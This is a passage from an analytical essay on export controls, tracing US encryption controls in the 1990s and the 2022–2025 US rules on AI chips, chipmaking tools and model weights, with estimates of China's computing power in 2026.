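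American companies warned throughout that foreign rivals would take their business. By March 1996 the security firm Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. The National Research Council examined brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and had doubts about their quality, since one British product accepted a key of a single character. A government study found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in, and American companies made over half of the world's sales of information technology. Large foreign powers already had their own ciphers, which the controls could not affect. The Council still concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, though it noted that Americans also used little encryption, so indifference was probably part of the reason.

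Foreign competition became a stronger argument against the controls as commerce moved online. In 1998 the United States persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to lift controls on mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, which might have held foreign companies to a similar limit. But after details emerged of Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic, European governments decided they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from the United States.

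In 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports passed five committees of the House of Representatives. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, announced that the administration would make similar changes, which let it keep control of the details. Military purchasing had also become a reason to loosen the rules, because the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and companies were unlikely to build in strong encryption that they couldn't export.

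The rules of 14 January 2000 largely removed key length as a test. Companies could export most retail products after a single review, which the government was supposed to finish within 30 days, and programmers could post open-source code if they notified the government. In June the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the United States made a similar change in July.

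The government kept some of its controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists review before sale, reports after export, and licensing for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. The government had stopped trying to delay ordinary users' access to strong encryption, but it could still see much of what companies were selling.

### Weak encryption at home

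The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where anyone could legally use any strength. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad and did not want to support two versions of each product. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption, but far more of them used the version on the internet, which was easier to get and had to be weak enough to export. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that buyers could replace, though many never would. Diffie and Landau believe the government came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one.

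Some of the damage outlasted the rules by 15 years. Many web servers still supported the old "export-grade" settings, and in 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks that exploited them, FREAK and Logjam. When a browser and a server connect, they first agree on which encryption to use. An attacker between them could tamper with this exchange to force them to use 512-bit public keys, the limit from the 1992 compromise. By 2015, an attacker could break keys of that size with modest resources and read the traffic. Users of up-to-date browsers were also at risk, even though their browsers had not requested weak encryption.

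### Which obstacles apply to AI models

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the encryption controls a failure and see the same problem in open-weight AI models. "Failure" seems a little harsh for a policy meant to cause delay. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, think they worked for forty of their fifty years. But they had clearly stopped working by 2000, and the reasons apply very unevenly to AI:

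| Why the controls failed | Open weights | Closed weights | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying cost almost nothing | Applies | Applies only after a theft or leak | Does not apply |
| The knowledge was already public | Applies | Applies to many methods, not to the weights | Applies to many methods, not to the weights |
| Other suppliers existed | Applies | Applies once rivals catch up | Applies once rivals catch up |
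| The constitution protected publication | May apply | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

Copying matters most for open weights, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A thief has to get into the developer's systems to copy closed weights, and customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. Those customers are easy to cut off, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as a serious risk for countries that depend on American models. The ability to cut them off also gives Washington a kind of control it never had over PGP.

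The encryption controls failed because a competent programmer could write a good cipher from a published description. The source code for the encryption program Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages. A published description of a leading AI model is much less useful to someone without the chips and data to train it.

Rival suppliers weaken all three kinds of control, though less immediately than they did for encryption. A sound 128-bit cipher is equally strong wherever its author lives, so one competent foreign supplier was enough to undermine controls on encryption. AI models vary more in capability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It beat earlier open models at exploiting software flaws, but it achieved the most severe kind of attack on none of 41 tasks, while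 the most capable closed models averaged about 20. Controls on the closed models could then still deny attackers some capability, but only while that gap lasted.

The constitutional argument is the hardest to apply to model weights. Fletcher's opinion relied on the fact that people read source code, and nobody reads model weights that way. It also expressly left much software unprotected. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study would have a better claim than a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access. But Fletcher's objection to unlimited official discretion could matter again, since BIS can impose a licence requirement by private letter.

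For research findings, the US government appears to have gone back to making requests. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA asked the two companies to pause cryptography research and confine any remaining work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA has disputed that account. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause. They said that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

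## The US controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, 2022 to 2024

Unlike a cipher, a leading AI chip cannot be made from a published description, and from 2022 the United States used this to hold back China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the main rule in October 2022 and revised it in October 2023 and December 2024. Each revision restricted products or purchases that the previous version had allowed.

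BIS began by sending letters to Nvidia and AMD, American designers of AI chips. In late August 2022 it told them that they needed licences to ship certain chips to China, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. BIS issued the general rule on 7 October.

### October 2022: chips, supercomputers and factories

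BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two thresholds. The first was for processing speed: the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second reaches that figure. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and chips with slow links sit idle much of the time.

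BIS reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial and restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers above a set speed. It also extended its controls to more foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

The provisions on chip factories reached further down the supply chain. They applied to any factory in China that made one of these products:

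- processors and other logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer;
- NAND flash memory, which stores files, with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of feature size) of 18 nanometres or less.

Exporters needed a licence for any item they knew would help make chips in such a factory, even if the item was on no control list. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to service machines there, including machines with no American content. The servicing rule could hurt a factory that had already bought all the equipment it needed, because chipmaking machines require regular servicing by specialists.

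BIS issued the controls without first publishing a draft for comment. A year later, BIS (2023) answered complaints about the speed by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

### October 2023: closing the A800 gap

Nvidia's A100 was just over both limits for chips. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. For Chinese customers Nvidia made the A800, which had the same processing speed but was legal to sell because its links ran at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia modified its next chip, the H100, in much the same way to make the H800. The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, so good engineers could work around the slower links.

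BIS acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models. The 2023 rule dropped the test of transfer rates and relied on two other measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that a chip can do. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2. If a chip runs at different speeds for different bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value it can reach. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is measured in square millimetres. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in newer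 chips, count towards the area.

The rule set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

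The density test stops a buyer from replacing a few big chips with many small ones. If a designer splits an A100 into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each also has a third of the speed on a third of the silicon, so the density stays at about 6.0 and the chips still need a licence. Four equal chips, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would not need one, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

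Nvidia's published specifications give the following results:

| Chip | Fastest relevant speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
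| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is below 3.2, the level at which a chip with that TPP would be controlled. To stay under both limits, Nvidia kept the H100's large die but cut its TPP by about 85%, accepting a wasteful use of expensive silicon to keep its Chinese customers.

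The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries besides China, because BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS promised to approve most applications for these countries unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. A companion rule added more chipmaking machines to the control list.

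### What TPP missed

TPP measures arithmetic performance, which is usually the bottleneck in training. Running a finished language model depends more on how fast the chip can read memory, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100.

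A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, all of which a chip must read to generate each token for a single user. The H20 can do this about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48, which limits them to that many tokens a second. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster on this task, despite having only 15% of the H100's TPP. Its advantage shrinks or disappears when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can then use each reading of the weights for all of them, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again.

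Memory bandwidth became more important from late 2024, when developers turned to reasoning models. These models write a lot of intermediate text before they answer, and developers train them partly by having them attempt problems many times. A chip that is good at generating text is therefore useful for training them as well as for running them. The export rule had ranked chips only by arithmetic performance, so one of the best chips for generating text could still be sold.

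### A supply chain with few makers

The United States could set such limits because every leading AI chip depends on a handful of companies in friendly countries. Nvidia designs its chips in California with software from a few mostly American firms. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips, printing the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Japanese companies supply many of the silicon wafers and much of the light-sensitive chemical that takes the pattern.

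The last main ingredient is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed right next to the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all advanced HBM.

The foreign direct product rule gave Washington authority over chip manufacturing in Taiwan, because TSMC's factories contain American machines. Under the 2022 rule, even a Chinese company needed a US licence to send its design for an advanced AI chip to a factory abroad if it had used certain American software to design the chip. BIS justified this by citing the risk that the finished chips would return to China and help its military.

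Chipmaking machines were harder to control, because ASML and Tokyo Electron compete with American toolmakers or make machines that no American company makes. The Dutch government had withheld permission to ship ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019, after American pressure. But ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines can also print quite fine patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times. Chinese factories reached the 7-nanometre generation this way, although it is slow and ruins more chips.

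In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished agreement. That July, Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list, without naming China as the target. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's newer deep ultraviolet machines, and a year later it added two older models. The United States had already claimed control over those two models because they contained American parts.

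Both governments had security worries of their own, and neither wanted American officials to decide what its companies could sell. It is hard to tell from outside how much each motive contributed. The arrangement resembles CoCom, whose members also preferred an informal deal to a public treaty. But the United States is in a stronger position now, because in CoCom's time it had no foreign direct product rule that covered so much of what its allies' factories made.

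### December 2024: foreign machines and stacked memory

By the end of 2024, BIS had found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying foreign-made machines that depended on American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two foreign direct product rules to stop this. One covers certain advanced machines bound for China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a wider range of equipment bound for specified companies on the Entity List. BIS expanded the list at the same time.

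Under either rule, a foreign machine can fall under US export controls because it contains just one chip from a factory that uses American tools. BIS presumes that every chip comes from such a factory. Since practically every modern machine contains chips, a toolmaker has almost no way to design American technology out of its products.

BIS exempted exports from a list of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. For the advanced machines, it also exempted exports from any country with equivalent controls. As under the earlier rule on American parts, governments could keep making their own licensing decisions if they adopted similar controls. The United States was using leverage over allies to help deny technology to a rival, so more than one of the five explanations can apply to the same clause of a rule.

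The 2024 rule also dealt with memory. It required licences for HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which covered every type then in production. It did not, however, apply to HBM already attached to a processor. China could no longer buy the memory for its own chips but could still buy the H20, which came with 96 gigabytes of it. (The fight over whether to keep selling the H20 came the next year.)

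BIS changed the definition of advanced DRAM for a similar reason. Factories could pack more memory into the same space by using more compact cells or stacking the chips, without crossing the 18-nanometre threshold. Under the new definition, DRAM is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or its density is above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Stacking raises the density, so a factory that makes HBM now counts as advanced even if its individual chips use fairly old technology.

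Some exceptions show that BIS was trying to avoid restricting ordinary chipmaking. One new licence exception lets a listed factory that makes only older chips keep buying older equipment, provided BIS receives 45 days' notice and regular reports. At first it applied to only one factory.

### China's chips in 2026

China's leading AI chips come from Huawei. To compare them with Nvidia's, analysts use H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The measure is convenient but, like TPP, ignores memory bandwidth, so it counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 even though the H20 has more bandwidth.

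Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Their combined computing power is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then assumed that each building contained the mix of chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened.

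Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, had about 14 times as much computing power when Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI compared the two. By 27 November, Epoch AI's page *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, 18 times Horinger's computing power.

Because China may spread its chips over more sites, total sales are also relevant. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips by the end of March 2026. They rate the 910C at about 0.76 of an H100. Even if the 910B matched the 910C, the total would be about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 alone had eight months later.

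These figures leave out other Chinese chip designers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. But they overstate what China can make by itself. In 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart some 910Cs and found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

Estimates of Huawei's annual output relative to Nvidia's vary widely. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* contends that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which implies a gap of more than 200 times. The estimates are too far apart for either to be trusted much on its own, but both put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

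Huawei's own behaviour also suggests that the American curbs were still limiting its chip supply. In August 2025, one of its executives claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Thirteen months later, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

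Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and Shilov describes clusters of 15,488 chips joined by optical links. This takes more electricity for the same work, which is less of a problem in China because it has plenty of power.

Chinese developers use these chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and starting to train new ones. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese processors.

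The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept its lead in computing power. The prediction about computing power has held up better. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones on sale, and the leading American labs had better models they had not released. The lag varies by task and was wide in government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability.

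A country with far fewer chips can stay within months of the leader because researchers publish many of their methods, developers can train a model on the output of a better one, and a tenfold increase in computing power makes a model far less than ten times better. But a chip shortage also limits how many people a country can serve and how many experiments its labs can run, and a comparison of the best models doesn't reveal those limits. Chips may also become more important. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of processors used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites forecasts that training runs will use millions by 2030.

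### Did the controls buy time or speed up self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls point to Horinger and Huawei's shortages. Critics answer that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market and a reason to develop faster. Both can be right, since a policy can make China try harder and still leave it with fewer chips for many years. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the shortage will last.

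Suppose that without controls China would add 100 units of computing power this year, and that the yearly addition would double each year. With controls it adds only 25 this year, but the extra effort they prompt makes the yearly addition grow 2.5-fold each year. The yearly additions with and without controls would then be equal after a little over six years. If the extra effort raised growth only to 2.2-fold, that would take more than fourteen years. Neither a single year's shortage, however severe, nor a single Chinese breakthrough is enough to tell these cases apart.

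Growth rates are therefore the best evidence. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese memory makers increase production. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, because Huawei can't get past 5–7-nanometre-class manufacturing processes. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of that kind is not due until 2030.

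If these forecasts are roughly right, self-reliance is advancing in memory and has stalled in processors. The obvious explanation is lithography. A Chinese memory maker can improve a good deal with the machines it already has, while a processor maker soon needs EUV. This suggests that the controls on machines have delayed China more than the controls on chips, and that a Chinese EUV machine would do more for Chinese self-reliance than any new Huawei product. Even smuggling might not help much. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

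It is harder to say how much of China's weakness the controls caused. Chinese chipmakers were well behind before 2022, and a good part of the gap would exist anyway. It is also hard to say how much the controls caused China's push for self-sufficiency, which critics blame on them. BIS noted in 2024 that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so the controls can't have created that ambition, though they very likely made private companies share it. The study of the 2007 rule found that kind of response among firms that had lost access to American goods.

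A clearer test would be to offer Chinese companies good Nvidia chips again and see whether they still bought Huawei's. If they went back to Nvidia, scarcity would explain their shift to Chinese chips. If they stayed with Huawei because they had rewritten their software or feared another cut-off, the controls would have done lasting harm to Nvidia's business in China. The later sales of the H20 and H200 came close to this test, but Beijing's pressure on Chinese buyers made the result harder to interpret.

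So far the controls have probably delayed leading Chinese processors by years and the best Chinese models by months. For a government that cares mainly about models, the delay to models is the one to use in judging whether the controls are worthwhile.

### A military aim and a broad rule

All three rules give military reasons. The 2022 rule cites faster battlefield decisions, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of citizens. The 2023 rule adds that advanced AI models could improve weapons and help China surpass the American military. The 2024 rule states that such models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

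The restrictions also cover civilian buyers, so a Chinese hospital or online shop needs a licence for an H100 just as a missile designer does. BIS defended this by arguing that China's military-civil fusion policy makes it harder to tell which items will serve a military purpose. Kot gives a similar explanation for why governments give up on listing individual companies.

One weakness of that defence is that an army's most sensitive projects may need only a few thousand chips, and a determined government can get that many past almost any control. The rules can more plausibly keep hundreds of thousands of chips out of a whole economy. They therefore make more sense as an attempt to slow Chinese AI in general, on the theory that progress in AI leads to military strength. CSIS reads them similarly, as controls on advanced AI more than on semiconductors.

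In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. This is almost exactly the relative-power explanation for export controls. In Mastanduno's terms, it moves the policy from a strategic embargo towards economic warfare, though only in one industry.

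The economic-rivalry explanation fits less well. Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its best products in one of the company's largest markets, whereas a government that wanted income for its own firms would have withheld machinery and kept selling finished chips. BIS also promised case-by-case review, rather than a presumption of denial, for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries. This helped Samsung and SK Hynix, which compete directly with Micron, and a government focused on economic rivalry would have had little reason to help them.

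Economic rivalry best explains the controls on memory chips and toolmaking. NAND flash goes mostly into phones, laptops and servers, and its connection to weapons is looser than that of AI processors. In the 2024 rule, BIS also restricted parts for Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and objected that China's plans would harm the "technology leadership" of the United States and its allies. American toolmakers would certainly welcome fewer Chinese competitors. But an official who thinks that a technological lead is the source of military power would have written the same provisions, so they are weak evidence against the relative-power explanation.

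## The AI Diffusion Rule: ranking countries and listing model weights, January 2025

The first three chip rules concentrated on China and on countries through which chips might reach it. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS required a licence to send the best AI chips anywhere in the world. It also put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a CSIS paper, describes how simple restrictions on China and a handful of other countries grew into rules on who could import chips, how many, where they could install them and how they had to guard them.

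The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, so nobody knows how it would have worked in practice. The rule still shows how the US government planned to ration computing power among friendly countries.

### Three groups of countries

The text of the rule, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorted the world like this:

| Group | Data-centre chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
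|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | No licence for companies based in the group, once the buyer has signed a certificate | No licence for companies based in the group, if they store the weights securely |
| Most other countries | Licence, presumption of approval up to a cap, then denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

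The partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The list matched no existing alliance. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out four former members of CoCom (Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle group at about 120 countries. Licence requirements depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was, so a Polish company needed a licence even for a data centre in Germany.

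Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap in chips was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

This was a running total for the three years, and BIS could double it to about 99,800 chips for a country whose government gave security assurances. The cap did not depend on a country's size, so India's was the same as Malta's. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre had about thirty times the computing power that the basic cap allowed a country.

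BIS counted only licensed chips towards the cap. A single buyer outside the embargoed countries could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

### Approved data-centre operators

A country could also host far more chips than its cap if an approved operator owned them. Under one of the rule's two kinds of approval, a company based in the partner group could apply once and then build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the partner group and at most 7% in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in India, more than India's cap, as long as it kept at least 500,000 in the United States.

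Companies based elsewhere, except in embargoed countries, needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. Each company's ceiling in each country rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027.

In return, operators had to accept American security standards and report their chips to BIS twice a year. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Companies from the middle group had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Operators also had to stop depending on AI chips and advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies.

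A government that wanted more than 50,000 chips in its country could let American companies own them or get its own companies to adopt American rules. The cap was low enough to make most countries with AI ambitions consider one of these options.

### The entry for model weights

The new entry on the control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. If each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, around 40% of its theoretical speed at 16 bits, 50,000 of them perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 58 days. A country could therefore have trained a model above the threshold without exceeding its cap, so the cap alone could not keep such training in the partner group. BIS also barred approved operators from training these models outside partner countries without permission. They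 could fine-tune one there, using up to 25% as many operations as the original training.

The rule was stricter about weights than about chips. A Brazilian company could expect approval for thousands of H100s but refusal for the weights of a leading closed model. That makes sense if the main worry is loss of control, since copied weights are much harder to trace than chips. The company could still use the model over the internet, because BIS did not restrict that kind of access. Such access became an issue again with the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

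Partner companies could store controlled weights in the middle group's countries if their data centres met the security conditions. The weights had to be on devices that held no other organisation's data. Operators also had to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, the six-month limit is about 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than ordinary home broadband.

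BIS did not control published weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, a law firm's guide to the rule, attributes this to BIS's general policy on published software and technology. The encryption cases suggest two more reasons for caution: free speech and the impossibility of recalling copied files. Oddly, an American developer would probably have been unable to send its weights to one carefully vetted bank in Brazil but could have posted them for anyone to download. BIS presumably relied on developers not to give away something so expensive.

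The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published one, even if their training had passed 10²⁶ operations. BIS planned to judge capability by an average of widely used benchmarks. Restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But the best published model could come from any country, so a Chinese lab could have removed American models from the US control list by publishing a more capable one.

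### Models trained abroad

BIS adapted the foreign direct product rule to cover models trained outside the United States, treating the data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. If the data centre used AI chips under US control, as nearly all did, the weights fell under US control too. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have reviewed the request with a presumption of denial. The same control applied to fine-tuned versions of the model.

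The entry also affected rented computing. If a Chinese company trained a large model on an American cloud provider's servers and then took the weights to China, it would be exporting a controlled item. BIS warned cloud providers to ask such customers about their plans. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the warning effectively restricted renting servers to Chinese companies for this purpose, and dropping the rule reopened the loophole.

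### The case for the rule

BIS justified the rule mainly by the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) repeated the December 2024 rule's warning that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and also cited cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS expected large benefits for health and education too, provided that vetted organisations ran the models under secure conditions. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, one aim was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, where a friendly government could step in if a developer had its weights stolen or built something dangerous.

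A worldwide licence requirement would probably also have made diversion harder. Under the earlier rules, a smuggler could buy chips in a country where sales needed no licence. The new rule meant that BIS would have known about nearly every large shipment, and a country that received only 50,000 chips could not have passed on 200,000. But small orders were exempt, so thirty shell companies whose owners hid the links between them could have bought a total of about 51,000 H100s a year.

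The strongest argument for the rule was probably that it exchanged access to chips for security. The United States would have had little influence over a foreign data centre once the chips had arrived, so it made sense to set the terms beforehand. Most governments want to protect such expensive buildings anyway, and approved operators could have grown well beyond the national caps.

### Objections from allies, Nvidia and others

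Governments in the middle group disliked being there. In May 2025 BIS itself said the rule had hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the research firm Kharon. The law firm O'Melveny reports that BIS saw damage to American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Oktay objects in *The US AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule would have divided countries into AI "haves" and "have nots" by their willingness to side with Washington against China.

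It is hard to see why Portugal should have had the same chip cap as Vietnam, even though supporters could argue that some countries are riskier than others and that the rule gave capped countries a way to get more chips. A short list of trusted partners was simple to run, but it insulted many countries that had done nothing wrong.

Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The company had sales at stake, although BIS came to share the industry's view that the rule would "stymie American innovation". But a cap on Indian purchases, like the loss of Chinese sales, costs Nvidia little as long as it can sell the same chips elsewhere.

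Other critics expected countries subject to the caps to turn to China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that promoting exports would help American companies win market share in large, fast-growing countries and spend the revenue on research. Exports would also give Washington more say when other governments wrote their rules on privacy and model safety. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) calls the American lead fragile and recommends that the United States export its chips, software and models together. It stresses that early sales have lasting effects. When Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020, replacing it was expected to take seven years and cost $650 million.

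This objection was weak in the short run because China had few AI chips to sell, as Huawei's shelved export plans showed. A country that had used up its cap would mostly have had to wait or let an approved operator build data centers there. And if switching suppliers is as costly as the Foundation believes, the first 50,000 American chips would also have tied buyers to American technology.

The objection is more convincing as a prediction about the 2030s, because a government that has been told how many chips it may buy has a good reason to help pay for an alternative. Chinese companies were also giving away capable open-weight models, and neither the chip caps nor the new entry for model weights could stop anyone from using them.

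### Twenty-two months on the books

The Trump administration left the rule in place for almost four months, although some accounts say that President Trump rescinded it as soon as he took office. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it with something simpler. Many readers mistook this announcement for the rescission itself, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) treats it as one. The department had encouraged the mistake by writing in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one.

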